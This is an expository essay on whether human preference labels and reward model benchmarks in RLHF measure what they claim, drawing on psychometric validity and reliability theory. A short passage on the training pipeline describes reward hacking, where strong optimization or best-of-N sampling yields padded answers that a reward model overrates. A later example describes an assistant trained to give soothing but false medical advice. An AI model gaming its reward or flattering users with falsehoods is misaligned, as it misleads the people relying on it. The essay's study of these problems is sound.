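# Human preference as a latent construct: what preference labels and reward model benchmarks measure

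## How rater choices are used to measure preference

Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them in stages. The developer first trains a language model, a program that predicts the next word or piece of a word, on a very large body of text. The model can then continue almost any passage fluently, but it often fails to follow instructions or produces made-up information. Next, the developer has people compare the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they chose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system toward a goal.

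Raters (often called annotators or labelers) compare the answers, and each judgment they record is a preference label. Developers treat these labels as measurements of an underlying preference, much as a nurse treats a thermometer reading as a measurement of body temperature. Whether this is justified is a question for psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures qualities nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety.

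### From one choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true as of its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer.

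Most people would agree with the choice of GPT-4's answer, since Zuma left office in 2018. But the label doesn't record why the rater chose it. The answer is correct, and it is also longer, more polite and more cautious, so a rater who didn't know who governs South Africa might well have picked it too.

The pattern for collecting such choices at scale comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whose intentions the raters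 had to guess. OpenAI also instructed raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same rater could have given the same pair opposite labels at the two stages without changing their mind about either answer.

The form of the question also affects what a label records. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* describes a common five-point scale, which runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, which has no midpoint and so forces raters to choose a side. Developers usually discard these gradations before training and keep only which answer won. A rater who could barely tell two answers apart then leaves the same record as one who found the losing answer dreadful. As Lambert points out, the winner is only better than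 the alternative shown, so both answers may be wrong.

From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

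Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Fitting a reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison, given in Lambert's chapter *Reward Modeling*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training reduces the total penalty by widening score gaps that match the labels and narrowing or reversing those that do not.

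The predicted choices depend only on the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of 105 and 104, so a reward on its own does not show that an answer is good. The formula also has no term for the rater, so it gives the same probabilities whichever of the 40 contractors is choosing. Developers mostly assume that preferences fit this formula, but whether they do is an empirical question.

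In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues write the goal as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. Strong optimization for high scores will produce answers that the reward model overrates, often repetitive or padded ones, a problem known as reward hacking. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward, without further training. This method is also prone to reward hacking, and a larger N makes an overrated answer easier to find.

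Not every current system uses this method. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, does without the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. Many developers have a language model compare the responses, which is far cheaper than hiring people. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so preferences aren't needed. According to Lambert, the makers of leading models have not made public how they divide the work between human and AI labels. Lambert also knew of no open model as of 2026 whose makers had released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

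### Testing the reward model

A reward model that scores answers badly will harm any model trained with it, so developers want to test it first. A reward model benchmark is a set of prompts, each with two or more answers, one of which the benchmark's makers have labeled as better. The score is how often the reward model gives that answer the highest reward. In *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, each prompt has one chosen answer and one rejected answer, so random guessing would score about 50%.

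In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by giving most prompts one right answer among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. They also based the benchmark on correctness instead of preference labels, which they considered too subjective. For factual questions, two language models had to agree that an answer was accurate. A short program checked whether answers followed instructions such as avoiding the letter u. Reward models fitted to raters' choices are therefore scored against an answer key that mostly doesn't depend on raters' preferences.

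Other tests do use human choices. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on pairs where people had picked a clear winner. On 376 general prompts, a proprietary reward model agreed with the human choice 74% of the time and a public one 60%. On 120 mathematics prompts, the figures were 88% and 71%. The samples are small, but they suggest that reward models match human choices more often when a question has a right answer, probably because people then tend to prefer the correct response.

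The developer ultimately cares about how good the trained assistant is, not about either kind of accuracy. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

### Constructs, latent variables, reliability and validity

Suppose a bathroom scale shows 83 kg every time an 80 kg person steps on it. The scale is reliable, because its readings are repeatable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. But the scale is not a valid measure of weight, because its readings are wrong. Now suppose a second scale gives readings spread evenly between 77 and 83 kg for the same person. A single reading can be off by as much as 3 kg, but the average of fifty readings will be close to 80. Averaging doesn't correct the first scale's error, because every reading is 3 kg too high.

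Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use height to illustrate a model in which each measurement equals the true value plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true value. Otherwise, more data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. Their example of the second case is height on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, makes the same distinction, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

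Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and considered this high for such a complex task. Agreement is evidence of reliability. Forty raters who were all biased toward long answers would agree often, but their agreement would not be evidence that the longer answers were better.

Validity also covers how a score is used. A perfectly accurate scale is still a poor guide to health. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programs that tried to find the patients with the greatest medical needs by predicting their medical costs. Costs are easy to record and can be predicted, but they depend on access to care as well as on illness. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one such system they made up only 18% of those selected for extra help, even though the calculations were correct.

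A better scale can check a measurement of weight, but no instrument can check a measurement of medical need or preference. A quality that a measurement is meant to capture but that nobody can observe directly is called a construct. Researchers represent a construct with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in a statistical model that explains the responses they can observe. In RLHF, the construct is preference, or sometimes helpfulness or quality. The latent variable is the reward r in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the observed response is the label. Jacobs and Wallach complain that computer scientists tend to conflate the construct with the latent variable, which is an easy mistake to make in reward modeling. A good fit shows that r predicts choices, but not whether r represents what people prefer, what they find easy to approve of, or some mixture.

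In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) urge the whole field to adopt these habits of thought. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found room for improvement when 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Benchmarks for alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits what people want from it, often targeted qualities with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness.

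### Three assumptions in the pipeline

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, spell out what has to be true for labels to work as measurements of preference:

1. The rater has a preference about the answers.
2. The rating task captures that preference.
3. When raters disagree, combining their labels recovers the true signal.

Researchers have mostly argued about how to combine raters' choices. In a growing body of work on "pluralistic" alignment, researchers argue that disagreement often reflects real differences in values, and that averaging it away silences minorities. They propose reward models for individuals or groups, or ones that predict a spread of opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues do not dispute the concern, but they argue that these proposals still assume the labels contain preferences to combine.

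Suppose a hundred raters compare answers A and B, and 60 choose A. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this split into a reward gap of about 0.4, regardless of why the raters chose as they did. It may be that 60 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. Or 20 may prefer A while the other 80 have no preference and pick at random, so about half of them choose A. Or all hundred may agree that A is more informative and B more comforting, but 60 took "helpful" to mean informative and 40 comforting.

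If the raters are firmly split, it makes sense to ask whose view should count, and a personalized reward model might serve both groups. If 80 of them picked at random, no voting rule can recover opinions they do not have, and a reward model personalized to one of them would be fitted to random choices. If they read the question differently, the remedy is a better question. The tally is 60 to 40 in every case, so a developer cannot tell from it alone which remedy applies. The developer therefore has to establish that the raters have a preference, and that the task captures it, before considering how to combine preferences.

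*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a family of reward models that includes the top scorer in Malik and colleagues' ranking. It concludes that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". When the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting.

Much of what preference labels record is consistent across raters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. Random choices would not be this predictable. But a shared liking for length or a confident tone would make choices just as predictable as a shared judgment of quality would, so the result supports reliability much more than validity.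 Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumptions probably hold where one answer is clearly better, and that someone who picks A three times out of four may have a weak preference that is worth training on. Their doubts are about harder, value-laden judgments, and their experiments compare the scores that one rater gives to identical or nearly identical items.

This leaves open how much of a preference label reflects a stable preference, how much reflects the rater's habits or the wording of the task, and how much is chance. It also leaves open what a reward model benchmark measures when its answer key comes from such labels, or from substitutes such as correctness checks and the judgments of other language models.

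## What a "true preference" could be

Suppose a parent asks a chat assistant whether honey is safe for a ten-month-old with a cough. Answer A is confident: "Yes. Half a teaspoon before bed is a safe, natural remedy." Answer B is hesitant: "I can't be sure without knowing more, but I don't think babies under one should have honey." Answer B is correct because honey can give babies botulism, a rare but dangerous illness. A rater who has never heard of this risk picks answer A.

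The label may accurately record which answer the rater preferred, even though it looks like a mistake. Whether it is wrong depends on what the developer wants it to measure, and a "true preference" could be any of at least four things.

### A state of mind that causes the choice

The most familiar idea is that a preference is a real state of mind that exists before the rater chooses and causes the choice. This fits the general account of measurement in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), which holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. A preference label meets them only if the rater has a preference and the opposite preference would have led to the opposite label.

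On this view the honey label is correct if the rater chose answer A because they liked it better, even though their belief about honey is false. The label would be wrong if the rater had misclicked or had picked whichever answer was on the left. If the rater had no preference and clicked only to reach the next question, the label doesn't record a preference at all.

A correlation is not enough to meet the second condition. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the example of thunder and lightning. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning rise and fall together because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but an instrument that measures the loudness of thunder does not measure lightning. Similarly, labels could track accuracy closely just because accurate answers tend to sound confident. If raters are responding to the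 confident tone, the labels measure tone, and nobody will notice until a case like the honey question, where the more confident answer is not the more accurate one.

A reward may not describe any individual rater's state of mind. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom and colleagues argue that when a statistical model describes differences between people, its causal claims do not automatically hold for any one person. Differences in intelligence may cause differences in test scores even if it makes no sense to say that John's intelligence caused his score. A similar confusion can arise with reward models, because a 60–40 split produces the same reward gap whether every rater leans slightly toward answer A or the raters are firmly divided. If they are divided, the gap describes only the group's choices.

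### The average of imagined repetitions

Classical test theory defines a person's true score as the average result of many independent repetitions of the same measurement. The idea comes from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a planet's position many times gets slightly different readings, and their average is a good estimate of the real position because the position stays the same and the errors cancel out. People, however, remember their earlier answers, learn and get tired, so their answers aren't independent. Borsboom describes how Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick addressed this problem in 1968 with a thought experiment borrowed from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown many times whether he is in favor of the United Nations, and washes his brain after each answer. Mr. Brown's true score is the proportion of his answers that are favorable.

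If the same rater saw the honey answers a thousand times, with their memory wiped each time, and picked answer A 900 times, the true score would be 90% in favor of A. A label's error is its distance from this average, so the rater's occasional choice of B contains more error than the usual choice of A, even though B is the medically correct answer.

This result is strange only if "true" means "correct", a reading that Borsboom complains the word invites. The true score depends on the test as well as the person, so a new question or screen layout produces a new true score. If the rater tends to favor the answer on the left, and A is on the left in every repetition, that tendency is part of the true score. Similarly, an 80 kg person has a true score of 83 kg on the bathroom scale that always shows 83. If Mr. Brown has no opinion about the United Nations and answers at random, he has a true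 score of 50%, the same as someone with strong and evenly balanced feelings. True scores help estimate how repeatable labels are, but they cannot establish that the labels measure a preference.

### A judgment made during the asking

The psychologist Paul Slovic doubts that people always have a preference before they are asked for one. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) illustrates three views of preference with a joke about baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used before him. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that people have preferences but can misread them. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their preferences directly. The third says they aren't anything until he calls them, which represents the view that people form preferences when asked. Slovic thinks the evidence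 favors the third view, at least for choices that are important, complex or unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment.

The main evidence is that people rank options differently depending on how they are asked. They will choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. Slovic compares this with weighing. A pan balance and a sliding scale agree on which of two objects is heavier, so it makes sense to say both measure weight. When choosing and pricing disagree, there is no obvious reason to treat either as the accurate measure.

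If the rater made up their mind about the honey answers while reading them, the label can't misreport an earlier preference, because there wasn't one. But the process that produced the label can still be bad. The rater may have skimmed the answers, or the question's wording may have influenced their choice. A rater might judge mostly by tone when asked "Which answer do you prefer?", but think about risk and pick B when asked "Which answer would you act on if this were your baby?" Slovic quotes a remark he made with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein that people who design surveys of this kind work as architects, not as archaeologists. They help build a preference, so they should take care to build one the respondent could defend.

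Slovic also cites an argument about informed consent from the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If a patient forms a preference while a doctor explains the options, the doctor has helped create that preference and is partly responsible for it, even if the doctor then defers to the patient. The same is true of a developer who writes labeling instructions, if labelers form their preferences while reading them.

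The views of the first and third umpires are closer than they sound. A judgment a rater forms in thirty seconds is a real state of mind while it lasts, and it can cause a click, so a label could be a valid measurement of it in Borsboom's sense. But the developer wants a reward model that will apply to other prompts, other screens and next year's users. Ghafouri and colleagues write that a constructed judgment is evidence of which considerations the rater weighs, but does not transfer cleanly to new contexts.

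### What the rater would choose if informed

A fourth account explains why the honey label looks like a mistake, which the other three do not. Philosophers who explain what is good for people in terms of their desires often idealize those desires, counting what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. The rater presumably wants babies to be safe and would switch to answer B after learning about botulism. The label is wrong because it differs from that informed choice, even if the rater gave the label sincerely and consistently.

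Nobody can observe the informed choice. In the honey case it is easy to guess, since the rater lacks one fact and almost everyone shares the goal. It is much less clear what a fully informed rater would choose if the question were whether an assistant should encourage someone to leave their marriage, and there may be more than one choice they could reach.

In the thought experiment, the informed rater should choose the answer they would want their uninformed self to receive, because a rater who knows all about infant botulism has no use for either answer and might find both tedious. This choice might well count against B too, since a parent in a hurry could ignore such a timid warning.

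Replacing raters' actual choices with the ones they would make if informed also carries a political danger, because a developer could dismiss any unwelcome label as ignorant. It would be safer to give raters sources and time to check them, then see whether they change their minds. The correctness checks in *RewardBench 2* avoid this problem by leaving out the rater. They can establish that answer B is true, but an informed parent would also care whether it is clear.

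How to fix bad labels depends on which of the four the developer has in mind. More labels from people who don't know about botulism would help estimate their average choice, but not what they would choose if they knew.

### How to show that labels measure what they should

Deciding what a label should measure does not show that it does so. Psychologists have argued for a century about what would.

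Early testers checked a test against a criterion, an outcome they already cared about. An employer who doesn't care whether applicants can arrange blocks will still use a block test if it predicts good work. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered cases where no outcome is good enough to serve as the standard. They proposed judging a test by a network of predictions. A theory of anxiety, for example, predicts what should correlate with anxiety and what should not. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. This correlation could reflect anxiety or academic ambition. But if the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

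The same reasoning applies to labels. If the honey label reflects concern for the baby, the rater should change it after learning about botulism, but keep it if someone rewrites answer A in a less confident tone. If it reflects a liking for confidence, the rater should do the opposite in both cases. A failed prediction doesn't show whether the fault lies in the labels, the other measurement or the theory.

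Cronbach and Meehl also explain how people can come to trust a measurement over the standard they first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot and cold. Later, thermometers proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why. Now people trust the thermometer when the two disagree. A reward model fitted to raters' choices could in principle become more trustworthy than its raters in the same way. But no comparable theory of helpfulness exists yet, so when a reward model and a careful rater disagree, there is no general reason to side with the reward model.

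Borsboom objects that psychology's networks are too sketchy to identify anything. If intelligence is whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behavior, many other qualities fit the description. The objection is at least as serious for helpfulness, because "whatever makes users satisfied and brings them back" describes flattery just as well. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this vagueness, but they thought a sketchy network still gave a construct whatever meaning it had, and that research would fill in the network.

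The psychologist Samuel Messick widened the idea of validity further. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he treats it as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. A measurement can fall short by leaving out part of the construct or by also measuring something outside it. A history exam written in difficult prose, for instance, partly tests reading. Deciding what lies outside the construct requires a definition of it. Messick points out that skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, a confident tone is irrelevant to an answer's accuracy, but it could be part of what makes an accurate answer helpful to a worried parent.

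Messick also counts the consequences of testing as evidence, but he distinguishes harm caused by faulty measurement from harm caused by accurately measuring something unwelcome. Suppose an assistant trained on preference labels starts giving soothing but false medical advice. The measurement failed if raters wanted accurate answers and the tone misled them, but if they wanted to be soothed, the labels were accurate and the mistake was training on them.

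Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a more practical method. Whoever wants to use a score writes out the whole argument from the responses to the intended use, with the assumptions behind every step, and then checks whether each step is plausible. For preference labels, the argument might run as follows:

1. The click records the rater's judgment.
2. The judgments of a few dozen raters stand for those of users in general.
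3. An answer that people judge helpful does help them.
4. Training on these judgments makes the assistant more helpful.

The honey label may well pass the first two steps, since many parents don't know about botulism either, but it fails the third. The high agreement between raters that Ouyang and colleagues found mainly supports the first two steps, so it would not reveal this failure.

Borsboom thinks that most of this work confuses validity with validation, the process of finding out whether a test is valid. He argues that validity depends on whether the test responds to the attribute, not on how anyone judges the evidence. To show that a sound interpretation doesn't make a test valid, he invents a "number test" that asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. The evidence strongly supports the interpretation "these scores measure nothing", but the test is still invalid. Usefulness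 doesn't establish validity either, he argues, because a test can be useful for reasons unrelated to what it measures.

Messick had already argued that scores depend on who is answering and in what setting, as well as on the test, so validity can't belong to the test alone. When collecting preference labels, for example, OpenAI had raters compare answers under one set of priorities for training and another for evaluation. Borsboom could answer that a comparison task with different instructions is a different test. Kane has resisted building validity on causal theories because causal claims are hard to establish. They are, but this only shows that validity is hard to establish. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition in the professional standards for American testing, which treats the interpretation of scores and their proposed use as one idea. Cizek (2016), in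 *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, would separate them, since evidence about what a score means can't justify what someone does with it. The health programs that used medical costs to find the neediest patients are an example.

Borsboom's definition is useful for preference labels because it requires a developer to name the state of mind that is supposed to cause them. But the definition is easy to satisfy. Borsboom holds that validity has no degrees and that bias and random error are separate technical questions. Labels that depended slightly on the quality of answers and overwhelmingly on their length would therefore count as a valid measure of quality. That may be acceptable as a definition, but it doesn't help a developer who is about to train a language model on the labels, because training will reinforce anything that raises the reward, including length.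 The developer needs both the causal claim and an argument like Kane's, which covers how strong the cause is and whether the labels suit the purpose.

### Whose judgment the label stands for

All of this assumes that the developer wants to know what raters prefer, which is often not the case, as Coyne points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The paper distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority by making decisions that bind the developer even when the developer disagrees. These roles call for different raters and different treatment of their disagreements.

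| Role of the raters | What a label should match | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would have chosen | People who judge as the designers do | Random error |
| Evidence about facts | The facts | People with relevant knowledge | Some raters are mistaken |
| Evidence about a community | The community's views | A representative sample | Views in the community differ |
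| Authority | No outside standard | A random, representative sample | A dispute that needs a fair procedure |

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also compared applicants' rankings with their own, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

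This screening was a sensible way to hire people who would apply OpenAI's standards. It would be a poor way to find out what the public thinks, because it removes people whose views differ from the researchers'. It would be an even worse source of authority, because only people who already agreed with the researchers would have a say. The screening probably also raised the raters' agreement with one another, which is a good sign under extension but isn't evidence that anyone outside OpenAI shared the standards.

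Other developers have used raters differently. In a 2022 Anthropic project that Coyne cites, researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne reads this as treating the raters' judgments as evidence. "Jury learning", a method from the same year, treats people's judgments as authoritative, and the developer decides which groups should determine a system's verdicts and in what proportion.

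Whether the honey label is right depends on the rater's role. If the rater's job is to extend the designers' judgment, the label is wrong because the designers would have chosen B, and they can simply overrule it. If the designers knew as little about honey as the rater, the label would be right. If the job is to give evidence about facts, the label is wrong because honey is dangerous for babies, and the remedy is to recruit raters with medical knowledge. If the job is to give evidence about what most parents would find convincing, the label may be accurate, and even valuable as a warning that false reassurance persuades parents. Raters have no authority over whether honey is safe, because a vote can't make it safe, but a representative group might have some authority over whether an assistant should answer such questions or send parents to a doctor.

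Coyne argues that developers should stop collecting a single overall judgment and use separate procedures for separate qualities. Checking a medication dose requires factual evidence, while judging offensiveness requires evidence about the community. The product's designers can choose its tone, but someone with the authority to decide should settle whether an assistant takes a stand on a political controversy. This seems right, though the developer must still decide how much each quality counts in the final reward. Borsboom calls socioeconomic status an index because researchers construct it from income, education and neighborhood instead of measuring it. If helpfulness is a weighted sum of accuracy, clarity and tone, it is also an index. The sum has no true value to match, though people can still argue about whether the weights are sensible.

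Most labeling instructions do not tell raters which role to take. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne observes that this leaves open whether they should follow company policy, their own convictions or the standards of their community. He suspects that this is one reason raters often disagree. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but if he is right, part of what developers treat as random error comes from raters judging answers by different criteria.

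## Random error in labels and what it does to accuracy scores

Suppose a reward model picks the same answer as the rater on 74% of test pairs. Some of the disagreements on the other 26% are the model's mistakes, but some may be the raters'. A rater who is tired or undecided between two similar answers will sometimes choose the one they usually like less. A developer who can't separate the two kinds of error doesn't know whether to improve the model or the labels. Psychologists faced the same problem with examinations and intelligence tests, and classical test theory was their first systematic method for dealing with it.

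### True scores, errors and reliability

The theory starts from one equation:

X = T + E

In the equation X = T + E, X is the recorded score, T is the true score (the average over imagined repetitions) and E is the error. Brennan (2021) calls this model "deceptively simple". The equation is true by definition, because E is the difference between X and T. The definition of T also implies that errors average out to zero and don't correlate with true scores. However, the model also assumes that the errors in different measurements are independent of each other, and this assumption can fail.

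Imagine that raters mark answers from 0 to 10. The marks vary partly because the answers differ and partly because of error. Since T and E are uncorrelated, their variances (the average squared distance from the mean) add up:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, Var(T) / Var(X). If the true scores and the errors each have a variance of 4, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5.

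Nobody can observe T, but the reliability can be estimated from two raters' marks for the same answers. If the raters' errors are independent and have the same variance, their marks are correlated only because both reflect the same true scores. The correlation then equals the reliability, Var(T) / Var(X).

Averaging several raters' marks leaves the true variance alone but divides the error variance by the number of raters. If one mark has reliability r, then:

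reliability of the average of n marks = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of several raters' marks from the reliability of a single mark. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it in adjacent articles in 1910 (Traub, 1997, *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*). If one mark has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two has 0.67, four 0.8 and nine 0.9, so each extra rater helps less than the one before. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated answers from language models, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine, which matches the paper's own estimate.

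### How error weakens a correlation

Early in his research on intelligence, Spearman noticed that repeated measurements of the same person's mental ability varied at random. In 1904 he used this to challenge Karl Pearson, who had found that brothers' mental traits correlated at about 0.5, just like their physical traits. Spearman argued that errors in measuring the mental traits had dragged the figure down, and put the real correlation for mental ability at about 0.8. He used this relationship:

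observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Independent errors make X and Y each vary more without making them vary together more, so their correlation shrinks. Psychologists call this attenuation, and dividing by the square root to undo it is the correction for attenuation. George Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* derives the same effect and warns that more observations don't remove it, so measuring more brothers would not have corrected Pearson's correlation of 0.5.

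Pearson objected angrily that Spearman's correction formula could give correlations above 1, and added that if two of Spearman's observers correlated at only 0.22, they must have been incompetent or badly instructed. Spearman replied that values above 1 came from sampling error and should be set to 1. Brown made the better objection that measurement errors are not really random. Spearman conceded that his correction covered only "accidental" errors and not "regular" ones. For regular errors, such as someone being ill during both tests, he thought the investigator should design a better experiment. The correction likewise can't remove a liking for confident answers from preference labels if most raters share it, because that is a regular error.

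In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three raters judged how similar in meaning the responses in each of 90 pairs were. An automatic measure that compares whole responses correlated at 0.417 with the average rating, and one that compares them sentence by sentence correlated at 0.606. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.5, the average of three would have a reliability of 0.75, and correcting for the remaining error would raise the correlations to roughly 0.48 and 0.70. Both rise in the same proportion, so random error in the ratings doesn't explain why the second measure does better. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, notes that the correction helps to show whether a correlation is low because of error or because two things are unrelated, but doesn't improve the measurements themselves.

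### Labels that take only two values

A preference label fits this theory less well than a mark out of 10. If choosing answer A is coded as 1 and choosing B as 0, a rater who would pick A in 90% of repetitions has a true score of 0.9, so every label they give is off by either 0.1 or 0.9. For a true score T, the error variance is T × (1 − T), which is 0.09 for this rater, 0.25 for one who picks A half the time and zero for one who always picks A. Classical methods usually assume that the error variance is the same for every rater, but here it depends on the true score.

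The problem gets worse if the true score means the answer the rater really prefers, which is also either 0 or 1. A wrong label is then too low when the true score is 1 and too high when it is 0, so the errors correlate with the true scores. Suppose raters really prefer A in half the pairs, and 80% of their labels are right. The labels and the real preferences both have a variance of 0.25, so dividing one by the other gives a reliability of 1 even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. In *A Congeneric Model for Platonic True Scores*, Joreskog, Linn and Werts (1971) constructed a model in which true scores have two values but errors still average zero and don't correlate with them.

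Keeping the classical definition is simpler for preference labels. Each true score is then the probability of picking A, which is 0.8 or 0.2 in this example. The true scores have a variance of 0.09 and the labels have a variance of 0.25, so the reliability is 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36.

### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people repeat their preference choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, a language model had written one answer with access to facts about the participant, such as hobbies and recent activities, and the other without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

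They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it only "slightly better".

To see what 68% implies, assume that a rater has a stable preference about each pair and that each label independently matches it with probability p. Two labels agree if both match the preference or both miss it:

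retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If each label has a 0.8 probability of being right, two independent labels agree with probability 0.64 (both right) + 0.04 (both wrong) = 0.68. So 68% agreement means 80% of the labels are right, because two labels disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

A model that always predicted the stable preference would therefore score only 80% against single labels. Taking the majority of three labels for each pair would raise its score to 89.6%, because all three match the preference 51.2% of the time and exactly two do 38.4% of the time. If a single label matches the preference with probability p, a model with true accuracy a scores a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p) against single labels. The second term covers the cases where the model and the label are both wrong.

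| True accuracy of the model | Score against single labels | Score against the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 74% | 81.7% |
| 80% | 68% | 73.8% |

The model that scored 74% at the start of this section could thus be right 90% of the time. Single labels also make models look more alike, shrinking a true gap of 10 points to 6. This is attenuation again, by a factor of 0.6, the square root of the labels' reliability of 0.36.

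More test pairs make the gap easier to detect but don't widen it. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, worked out how many imperfectly labeled test items are worth one perfectly labeled item, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. In the example above, about four single labels are worth one perfect label for estimating the accuracy of the 80% model, and about six for the 90% model.

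### How firm the 80% ceiling is

With only 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from about 57% to 79% even if the comparisons were independent, so p could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.88. The comparisons also came from only ten people, which makes the uncertainty larger. The difference between "much better" and "slightly better" is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

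The two labels may not be independent either. Traub reports that in 1937 Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson objected to retests because people remember their first answers, which makes agreement too high. A genuine change of mind makes agreement too low, because the formula counts it as error. The scale also let participants answer "about the same", so those who moved there from "slightly better" counted as disagreeing with themselves even though they hadn't switched sides.

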